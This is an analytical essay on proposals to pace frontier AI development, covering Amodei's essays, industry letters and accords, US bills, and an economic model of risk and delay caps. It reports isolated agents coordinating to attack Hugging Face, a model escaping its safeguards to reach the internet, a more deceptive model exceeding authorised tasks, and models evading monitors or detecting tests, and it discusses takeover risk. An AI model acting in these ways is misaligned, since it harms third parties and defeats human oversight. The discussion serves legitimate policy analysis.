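In June, Amodei asked only for safety testing. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he explains that Anthropic had so far campaigned mainly for laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures. Nobody yet knew what form the dangers would take, and he accepted, as the founders of e/acc do, that regulators often lack the information to write good rules. He thought this changed when Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, showed that AI could endanger the financial system and critical infrastructure through cyberattacks.

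Amodei now wanted governments to regulate the most advanced AI like aircraft. Outside experts would test every model above a certain amount of training compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could then block a model's release. These rules would apply only to release, so a company could keep improving its unreleased models at full speed. He added that stricter measures might become necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft.

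He wanted regulators to move faster on medicine. A new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American or European approval process, and he suggested that simulations could replace some of the experiments once they work well enough. If such reforms cut two years from the process, patients would get AI's cures no later with a two-year slowdown than they would have under the old rules without one. The slowdown would still delay those cures compared with making the reforms alone.

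On 28 July, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier", as quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and Fortune (2026) describes the tools as a way to slow AI if that ever becomes necessary. The signers wanted the tools because the leading companies thought they might be close to automating AI research, and it was hard to predict how much this would speed up progress.

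Amodei signed the open letter, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta and the head of AI safety at Google DeepMind. A day later, Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 signers, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter, and called it the most important open letter in years. It asked for much less than the 2023 letter, but it came from people who would have to carry out any slowdown themselves. Methods for checking what happens in data centres take years to develop, so people can agree to start developing them while disagreeing about whether to use them.

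### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, Amodei called for an actual slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of view. The first is that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, which supports him.

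His second reason was an incident in July, when OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR's investigation in August found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on a message board, and that about 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The attack did little damage. Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable group with the same faults could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic, so he wanted every company to act as if this failure had been its own.

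The incident is good evidence that agents can cooperate in ways their developers did not intend, but weaker evidence for the forecast, which assumes that agents' abilities will grow quickly while their faults remain.

Amodei proposed three steps, not necessarily in this order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step at once.
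2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with help from their governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify that the others comply.

Evaluators would make it harder to break a promise to slow down, but they would not slow development by themselves. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep to a safe pace only if each finds out quickly enough when the other cheats. Evaluators inside American companies could reveal cheating by American rivals, but not a hidden project in China.

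Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023. Models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying alignment in them would have been like studying human psychology in bacteria. He considered current models far more informative. He believed researchers could greatly reduce the risk if a slowdown gave them "even an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability.

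This is much the same as Bostrom's argument for pausing late, and it requires fast safety progress. To halve the risk in two years, researchers would have to cut it by about 29% a year. If McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year is right, a 20% risk would fall only to 18% in that time. But even if superintelligence would end all deaths, and only people alive today count, lowering a 20% risk by only about 1.2 points would be enough to justify a two-year delay.

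The comparison with bacteria is only about alignment research. Governments could have used a pause in 2023 to learn how to track chips and verify agreements, which Amodei's third step now requires.

China is the greatest difficulty for the plan. Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China, according to *AI*, a newsletter post about the essays (Parekh, 2026). A slowdown of one or two years would use up the whole lead unless China slowed too. Amodei wants the United States to negotiate with China about safety while restricting its access to advanced chips. Anthropic has also argued that democracies must stay ahead, and that their lead in computing power is the most important part of their advantage. Chip restrictions could lengthen that lead, allowing more time for safety work without an agreement. They could also make an agreement harder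 to reach, since China would be negotiating with a country that was trying to hold it back.

In early October, Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety despite progress at a summit with Xi Jinping, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). But his government had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

### Support, self-regulation and a lawsuit

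Parekh writes that Altman, Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft agreed with Amodei's September essay within hours. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips that most AI companies use, disagreed. A slowdown could cost Nvidia a lot of business. Parekh adds that Washington called the proposal a hoax.

The supporters did not all want to slow the same things. OpenAI called for shared international standards in *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, published nine days after Amodei's essay, but also listed building an automated AI researcher among its main goals. It planned to use this researcher for alignment work and wanted people to remain involved. But automated research is the main cause of the acceleration that worried Amodei.

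Trump preferred to let the companies regulate themselves. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards, and refers only vaguely to future laws. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said they were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Amodei signed but told reporters it was only "a start".

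The accord supports something like Amodei's first step. But it is voluntary (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), so a company that broke it would mainly risk embarrassment.

Companies that want to slow down together also have to consider competition law, which generally forbids rivals from agreeing to limit what they produce. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies' leaders had in effect made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*). Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow talks about safety, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

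Publicly supporting a policy is much weaker evidence of an illegal agreement than a secret deal to delay products would be. Still, the suit gives company lawyers a reason to discourage detailed talks about pace. In the US Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (November 2026), most of the antitrust experts who responded opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. If a law limited every company's pace, the companies would not need their own agreement.

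### Five principles and a waiting period

Amodei outlined such a law on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, names five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier:

1. **Risk assessment.** A company assesses the risks each time it starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and publicly discloses serious incidents.
2. **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders test the models. The government can block a release, and also training or internal use, if the risk to the public is unacceptable.
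3. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company has to admit them.
4. **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company has to wait, at first for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a significantly more capable model to improve the abilities of later ones. An agency could make the wait much longer.
5. **Pacing the frontier.** Once models reach certain levels of capability, a company cannot train or deploy them without matching improvements in safety and security.

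The power to stop training and internal use goes well beyond the June proposal, which was about release. Amodei also wanted to leave states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and to keep companies liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care.

During the waiting period, researchers trying to make AI more capable would have to rely on older models and their own work. Safety researchers could use the new model immediately. How well the rule works depends on what counts as "significantly greater capabilities", because a company might avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps. The two kinds of research would also be hard to separate, since a method that makes a model more reliable can make it more useful for almost anything.

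Amodei still considered a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He thought authoritarian states must not build AI first, expected great benefits from AI, and believed people could build it safely. He argued that the risk of disaster depends on the choices of developers and governments, who could make it "very small" with the right choices, and he rejected the comparison of building AI to rolling dice with fixed odds.

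Amodei is right that the risk is not fixed; if it were, there would be no reason to wait for safety research. But the risk could still be large after two years of hard work. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, complains that Amodei asserts without argument that good management and moderate caution will be enough.

### How much time the measures would gain

Anthropic also took several steps of its own, which Amodei described as experiments rather than permanent commitments:

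- For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable.
- It postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next generation of models from November to January at the earliest.
- It paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters for detecting misuse.
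- It had moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving more than 100 others.

*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that no safety or security incident caused Anthropic to delay the model. The company planned to spend the time on alignment and on protecting the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. Constantin also reports that Anthropic will extend the delay if this work is not going well enough by January.

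*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's takeoff model to estimate how much time the waiting periods would gain.

| Waiting period | Delay before AI fully automates AI research | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

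These are the middle values of wide ranges. The second row is also based on the generous assumption that the wait applies to every small improvement in a model. Even so, the gain is less than half a year, while Amodei hoped for one or two years. The rest would have to come from longer waits or from his fifth principle, which could stop development for as long as safety lags behind.

Lifland thinks postponing pretraining adds even less time before dangerous capabilities arrive, only two or three days or perhaps slightly more, because the company's other research continues in the meantime. Amodei called the same six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both can be right, because Amodei was describing how far the delay sets Anthropic back, while Lifland was estimating how much time it gives everyone. Giving up half of a three-month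 lead to gain the world three days is hardly worthwhile for one company, except as an example to others. If all its rivals had to wait as well, no company would fall behind.

Olle Häggström, who had criticised Bostrom's paper, was much harsher. He had compared the September proposal to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the slower speed to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). If AI goes through six more generations of Claude before it reaches a critical level, as he supposes, the waits would add at most twelve weeks.

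The comparison with a car is fair if researchers learn nothing about alignment by training stronger models. In arguing for pacing, Amodei assumes that they learn something from each new model. But if so, they could also stop training stronger models for a while and study the ones they have.

Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. He would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown, one of four options the AI Futures Project has set out. American companies would resume only if China insisted on racing, and then as slowly as they could without losing. He expects it would take many years to make the risk very small, far longer than the American lead.

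His disagreement with Amodei is therefore largely about how hard alignment is. If alignment takes a year or two of work, the United States might get enough time by using up its lead over China and restricting China's access to chips. If it takes a decade, American law cannot provide enough time without China's cooperation.

### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On the day Amodei's second essay appeared, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. They wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than surrender humanity's control over its future. In 2023 Altman had defended building AI early as a way to keep takeoff slow. Now he wanted AI companies to agree on a series of capability thresholds and pass each one only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. The limits could rise as safety methods improved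 and people became more capable.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI suggested measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score means better predictions. Under the proposal, the first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. OpenAI did not say where that threshold would be, who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen if a company exceeded them.

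Researchers can calculate perplexity without deciding which human jobs to test, but a legal limit based on it would be easy to get round. Developers can make a model much better at long tasks by giving it tools, more time to think or further training through trial and error, without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A group of agents can also do things that one agent can't, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

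OpenAI's proposed ceiling also differs from the waiting periods in Amodei's fourth principle, which would delay AI progress repeatedly but not limit how capable AI could eventually become. The ceiling would allow very fast progress up to a set level, then stop it until the safeguards caught up. That could prevent a dangerous launch even if takeoff was quick, provided that somebody noticed in time that a model was about to cross the ceiling.

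### Promises and conduct

OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after one of its models got round security safeguards and gained unauthorised access to the internet. It also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, and the Wall Street Journal reported that it was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks people had authorised (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). OpenAI had already taken these steps when Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, sarcastically suggested that Altman could do something about the pace himself.

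Giving up a planned release is stronger evidence of caution than an essay, because the company loses sales. But OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. Basu also mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI's leaders had disregarded internal safety concerns months before the company's models started breaking into other organisations' computers.

Anthropic's record is mixed too. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. In June, as The Decoder noted, it released Claude Fable 5 in the same week that Amodei published his essay on regulation. In September Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down, but on 9 November Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. The next day it announced that it had met its own threshold for AI speeding up research. The pause in general releases became public only at the end of that month.

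None of this strictly contradicts Amodei, who said that pacing does not mean stopping. He also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that people could not build AI safely. But the company would make that judgment itself, and by February it had already given up a commitment of this kind.

On 18 November, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public, the Center for AI Safety published a statement that called the company "not a safe AI company". The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026) reports that the statement accuses Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and that the organisers also cited the February decision. The signers included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. Some were safety researchers and others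 were accelerationists, so they are unlikely to have agreed on how fast AI should advance. By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatures.

Amodei's defence is a strategy he calls the Race to the Top. When engineers choose Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which usually become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company and that being ahead also speeds up the field. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is then encouraging its rivals to race to superintelligence as well as to adopt its safety practices, and that this is a bad trade if even the best current practices are far from good enough.

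The strategy can spread measures whose drawbacks are small compared with the recruits they attract. It is less likely to spread a long delay, because engineers and customers also want the best model. One day before Amodei announced his delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in the ability of its Gemini models, according to Constantin. Anthropic's shares nevertheless rose by about 8% in early trading after the announcement, Parekh reports. Investors may have expected the delay to cost the company little, or thought that rules for everyone would protect its position.

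There were also doubts about what Anthropic's staff were aiming for. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) mentions a report that some employees had come to expect humanity to safely hand over authority to superintelligent systems. Amodei disputed the report and rejected the idea that people should give up their free will to AI. For anyone who thinks the public should decide whether to hand over authority, an outside limit on pace is safer than relying on a company's assessment of itself.

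### Bills in Congress and the British plan for the G20

By 4 December members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, and none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The proposals differ in how directly they address the pace of AI development.

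| Proposal | What it would do |
|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | Lets the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow |

Of the three, the SAFE AI Act is closest to what Amodei asked for. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. It was still a discussion draft, with one Republican supporter, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until the middle of 2028. If the acceleration continued as Cotra's simple extrapolation suggests, superintelligence would arrive before then, so the limits might come too late unless Congress shortened the wait or the companies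 slowed down voluntarily.

The political prospects may be improving. Lotz notes that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift after the November elections and that calls for new restrictions are growing. Trump remains an obstacle because he prefers self-regulation and can veto a bill.

Britain proposed an international agreement on the day Amodei and Altman published their essays. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, November 2026) sets out Andy Burnham's call for countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Burnham warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

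The G20 includes both the United States and China, so it could discuss issues that no American law can settle. But Burnham's list does not include a limit on pace, so countries could agree to every item on it and continue to race. Independent checks would still be useful if countries later decided to slow down, because each would need to know whether the others were slowing down too. Burnham has indicated that these international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee called for such a bill in September.

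## Whether a cap on risk and a cap on delay can both be kept

A law that paces AI has to limit two things at once. Development must stay safe enough to be worth continuing, and it must not fall so far behind schedule that a less careful rival takes the lead. On 5 August 2026, a week after the employees' open letter, the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* offered the American government four options:

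1. A temporary pause on improving frontier models. Companies would use all their computing power to serve outside customers.
2. Minimum shares of computing power, for example 70% for outside customers and 25% for published safety research. That would leave 5% for making models more capable.
3. A lag on the models that companies use for AI research. They could use only models that finished training some time ago, perhaps nine months.
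4. A monthly limit on risk. Outside assessors would estimate the existential risk from each company's work, and the government would require it to stay below, for example, 1% a month.

The project would begin with the pause, which needs the least preparation, and work towards the risk limit, using the second or third option on the way.

The second option requires companies to publish their safety research because regulators can't reliably tell it from capabilities research. A company that used its safety share to make models more capable would pay for the work and then have to give the results to its rivals. But researchers might avoid testing safety methods on a company's best code if they had to publish it. The project would therefore start with a share of about 5%, adjust the publication rules, and raise the share later.

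The lag is a longer version of Amodei's waiting period. It would delay the point at which an AI could sabotage research on its successor or give the successor its own goals. It would also slow progress most when takeoff is fast, so people who doubt that AI will rapidly improve itself have less reason to object.

The AI Futures Project considered a well-run risk limit the best of the four, because it rewards anything that makes AI safer, including designs that are less efficient but easier to monitor. It is also the easiest to abuse. A government could punish a company it disliked through a biased risk assessment, and nobody could prove the bias, whereas everyone can see whether a company has broken a rule about computing power.

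### One per cent a month

The project illustrated the risk limit with its example of a full-speed takeoff, which lasts 18 months and carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. The limit lowers that chance to about 40% while the United States stays ahead of China. This comes to roughly 1% a month for each of three leading companies.

A 40% risk corresponds to a cumulative hazard of 0.51, and three companies sharing that equally over 18 months would each account for about 0.95% a month. But slowing down makes takeoff longer. If it lasted 30 months and each company reached its 1% limit every month, the total risk would be 59%. A monthly limit doesn't cap the total risk unless the number of months is also limited.

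The project calls this 1% threshold "enormously high". American aviation rules allow at most a one in a billion chance of a catastrophic failure per flight-hour. A 1% risk spread over a month is about 14,000 times that per hour, and the failure here would be the permanent disempowerment of humanity, possibly its extinction. The project still thought companies might find it extremely difficult to get the risk down to 1%.

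China's progress limits how long American companies can delay. The project put the American lead at four to eight months, but estimated that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because much of its progress comes from copying American models and methods.

### How safety research makes room for a ceiling

Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, built a model to find out whether a regulator could guarantee both a cap on risk and a cap on delay. The cap on risk applies to the combined monthly hazard from all three companies. Under the cap on delay, no level of capability may arrive more than 12 months later than it would at full speed. This cap covers every level because a rival could overtake at any point.

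At full speed, the developer in Gan's model devotes 45% of its computing power to customers, 50% to capability research and 5% to safety research. Total computing power doubles every six months and AI speeds up the research, so the developer crosses the upper half of the capability range in only the last three months. Three-quarters of the danger also occurs in those months.

The monthly hazard is

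[h(F) + k(F) × pace] × e^(−S).

Here F is the level of capability, h is the state risk from running a system at that level, k is the step risk from each unit of further progress, and S is the stock of safety knowledge. Adding 0.69 to S halves the hazard. Knowledge gained from research on one model also lowers the hazard from later models.

In the main scenario, a month of safety research using the usual 5% of computing power removes 8.3% of all later hazard, a rate Gan calls the fitted productivity. Using more computing power helps, but with sharply diminishing returns. Putting all of it into safety research, twenty times the usual share, makes knowledge grow only 2.74 times as fast.

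The smallest productivity that could satisfy both limits follows from the most dangerous model, the last one.

1. Without any safety knowledge, simply running the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. At that rate, a catastrophe within a month would be 94% likely.
2. The ceiling is 0.0492 a month, or about 1.6% for each of the three companies. Safety research therefore has to cut the hazard by a factor of about 57, which requires S to reach 4.05.
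3. With all computing power in safety research at the fitted productivity, S grows by 0.236 a month. Reaching 4.05 takes 17.2 months.
4. The deadline allows 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of delay.
5. If research were only 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive as the fitted value, it would need all 30 months. Below that, no rule can satisfy both limits.

Even 0.57 is too generous, because a developer that puts everything into safety research for 30 months never builds the final model. Gan therefore finds a workable policy, in which the developer spends all its computing power on safety research for 12 months and then follows the original schedule a year late. By then its total computing power has quadrupled, so it can repeat its full-speed progress with an eighth of that power instead of half, and put the other seven-eighths into safety.

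This policy meets both limits if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value. It needs more than the minimum mainly because training the last model adds as much hazard as running it, so the developer has to halve the danger once more. Between 0.57 and 0.69, Gan's results don't show whether any policy would work.

### What customers would lose

The safest version of the policy leaves customers with nothing until month 30. Gan measures their loss as a share of the value they would have received at full speed, and accounts for better models also arriving later.

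| Policy | Lowest productivity at which it satisfies both limits | Catastrophe risk at fitted productivity | Service value lost over two years | Service value lost over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | Breaks the ceiling | 75% | None | None |
| Learn for 12 months, then put all spare computing power into safety | 0.69 | 2% | 100% | 13% |
| Learn for 7.5 months, then split the spare computing power with customers | 1.00 | 8% | 52% | 4.1% |
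| Learn for 12 months, then return to a 5% safety share | 1.08 | 9% | 51% | 4.7% |

If research productivity is 0.69, the safest policy leaves a risk of 8%. Gan compares this with a risk of 75% at full speed, but full speed would be even riskier if research were that weak, so the real gap is larger.

The five-year losses look small because AI services become far more valuable late in the period, when customers again get their usual share. Two years without customers would be much harder on a company. The model assumes that computing power keeps doubling every six months under any rules, but a developer with no sales might not be able to afford the chips. The policy depends on those chips, so the government or investors would probably have to pay for them.

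In a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan asks whether extra computing power for safety should come from customers or from capability research. Taking it from customers reduces their services immediately. Taking it from capability research leaves those services intact at first but slows progress at the frontier, so customers wait longer for better models and for the computing power that becomes free once capability research ends.

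### When to pause

In the main scenario, a 12-month pause for safety research is most useful at the very start of takeoff. It cuts the risk from 75% to 15%, because the new knowledge reduces the risk from everything that follows. The start is still the best time to pause even if safety research becomes three times as productive during takeoff, so Bostrom's reason for pausing late, that researchers learn more from stronger systems, isn't enough by itself to make a later pause better.

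The answer changes if early knowledge also goes out of date. When research becomes three times as productive and half of the knowledge is lost during takeoff, the best pause starts after about nine months. Waiting helps only slightly, since the risk is 27%, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. The developer can also break the risk ceiling before a late pause begins.

Losing knowledge weakens the guarantee more. If half the knowledge fails to carry over to later models, learning first satisfies both limits only if research is at least 1.07 times as productive as the fitted value. A method that works on today's models but fails on their successors would use up the year of delay for little benefit.

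### Why slowing down can add danger

If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down only adds state risk, because developers spend longer with each dangerous model. Gan tests a version of the minimum shares that leaves 7.7% of computing power for capability research and causes exactly a year of delay. In that case, this raises the risk from 75% to about 80%. A 21-month lag on research models causes the same delay but raises the risk from 75% to about 92%, because most of the extra time comes near the end, when the models are most dangerous.

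An early pause can reduce risk even if nobody learns anything from it. A 12-month pause at the start adds only 0.028 to the cumulative hazard, because the first model is fairly safe. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so the developer then gets through the later, more dangerous levels faster, which subtracts 0.201. The total risk falls from 75% to about 70%. If the pause starts after month 12.8, it adds more hazard than it removes.

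This benefit comes from the overhang that opponents of a pause usually fear. It depends on a given step being no riskier when developers take it quickly. If haste makes them miss warning signs, catching up after a pause could be more dangerous than never pausing, so this result is a poor reason to pause without doing safety work.

Fixed shares make the delay predictable but leave the risk uncertain. A risk ceiling limits the monthly hazard instead, so the delay can grow. The developer slows down only when the ceiling requires it, and then moves the freed computing power into safety research. In the table, full speed carries a 75% risk in every row.

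| Productivity of safety research | Delay under the ceiling | Total risk under the ceiling | Delay under fixed shares | Total risk under fixed shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted value | 12 months | 65% | 12 months | 16% |
| Half | 25 months | 82% | 12 months | 40% |
| A quarter | 52 months | 95% | 12 months | 60% |
| None | Never finishes | Approaches 100% | 12 months | 80% |

The ceiling works poorly here because the developer runs at full speed for the first 13 months and does most of its extra safety work afterwards. If research is weak, the developer then spends years just below the ceiling, and the small monthly hazard adds up. The policy of learning first stays under the same ceiling with far less total risk. A regulator who cares about total risk should therefore limit it directly or require the safety work to come early.

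### The guesses behind the thresholds

None of the important numbers in this model was measured. The AI Futures Project gave the 18 months, 75% and 40% "for the sake of example" and said it was highly uncertain about takeoff speed and the difficulty of alignment. Gan derived the productivity of safety research from these figures by assuming that a 12-month pause at the start caused the fall from 75% to 40%, then calculating how much knowledge that would take. Gan also fitted the ceiling, setting it at the level that would cause exactly a year's delay.

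To keep both limits, safety research at its usual share must remove at least 4.8% or 5.8% of later hazard every month, which is 0.57 or 0.69 of the fitted productivity. McAleese's guess of one percentage point a year, starting from a 75% risk, comes to about 0.2% a month, roughly 3% of the fitted productivity and far too low to keep both limits. McAleese wrote in 2022, before AI could do much of the research, so the guess may be badly out of date. Amodei argues that today's models make safety research much more productive, but he gives no rate that a regulator could use.

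Some of the guesses affect the thresholds less than one might expect. With a 36-month takeoff, the thresholds fall only to 0.50 and 0.59, although customers then lose 43% of five-year services under the safest policy. A full-speed risk of 5% or 10% changes neither threshold, provided the regulator tightens the ceiling in proportion. But if the full-speed risk were 10% and the ceiling stayed at 0.0492, the first threshold would fall from 0.57 to about 0.21 under the same formula.

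The length of the lead matters more. With the same ceiling, a six-month deadline would raise the minimum productivity to 0.72, and a two-year deadline would lower it to 0.41. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) argues that the real American advantage is having about nine times as much AI computing power as China, rather than a research lead of a few months. If so, American companies might be able to slow down for longer, because they could use the extra chips to run more AI researchers later. This argument depends on keeping chips out of China during the slowdown.

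### What regulators would have to measure

To guarantee both caps, a regulator would need to know how dangerous each model is to run, how much danger comes from training the next one, how much a month of safety research reduces both dangers, and how well the results of that research carry over to stronger models. It would need reliable lower bounds for the last two, since relying on averages would leave a large chance of exceeding a cap.

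Aviation authorities measure risk by counting failures, but nobody can do that for a catastrophe that happens only once. Researchers can count smaller failures, such as how often a model deceives its users or evades a monitor, and see whether a new safety method makes them rarer. They can also test whether the method still works on the next model. But nobody knows how to convert these results into a probability of takeover, and models may recognise the tests and behave differently.

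*Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), published on the AI Futures Project's own blog, uses this to argue against the option the project had preferred in August. Westover says nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Under pressure to let development continue, assessors would probably approve dangerous models, and the companies would go on as before with official approval. Lifland agrees that disputed judgements are unavoidable but would still let the government block models, because the alternative is to trust companies to judge themselves.

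By November the project had therefore turned to computing power, which is easier to count. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their computing power and that outside auditors check the reports. Nearly every form of pacing needs this, because a company could otherwise do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips.

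In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) estimate that limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. They consider this "most likely insufficient" to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to arrange something more durable. They would count anything that makes models more capable as capability research, even if it also makes them safer.

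Dean and Larsen (2026) concede in the full version of the proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, that companies determined to cheat could defeat the basic audits. Extra measures might limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total compute, a company allowed 5% for capability research could secretly use 11%, and in Gan's model it would advance about one and a half times as fast.

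With better audits, a regulator would know how much safety research companies do, but not how much protection it provides. Evidence about that protection would be valuable even if it only ruled out the worst cases. In Gan's scenario, a regulator who can rule out safety research productivity below 0.69 of the fitted value can satisfy both limits by giving up 13% of five-year services. One who can rule out anything below the fitted value can do so by giving up 4.1%. A regulator who can't rule out a productivity of half the fitted value has to loosen the risk ceiling or extend the deadline.
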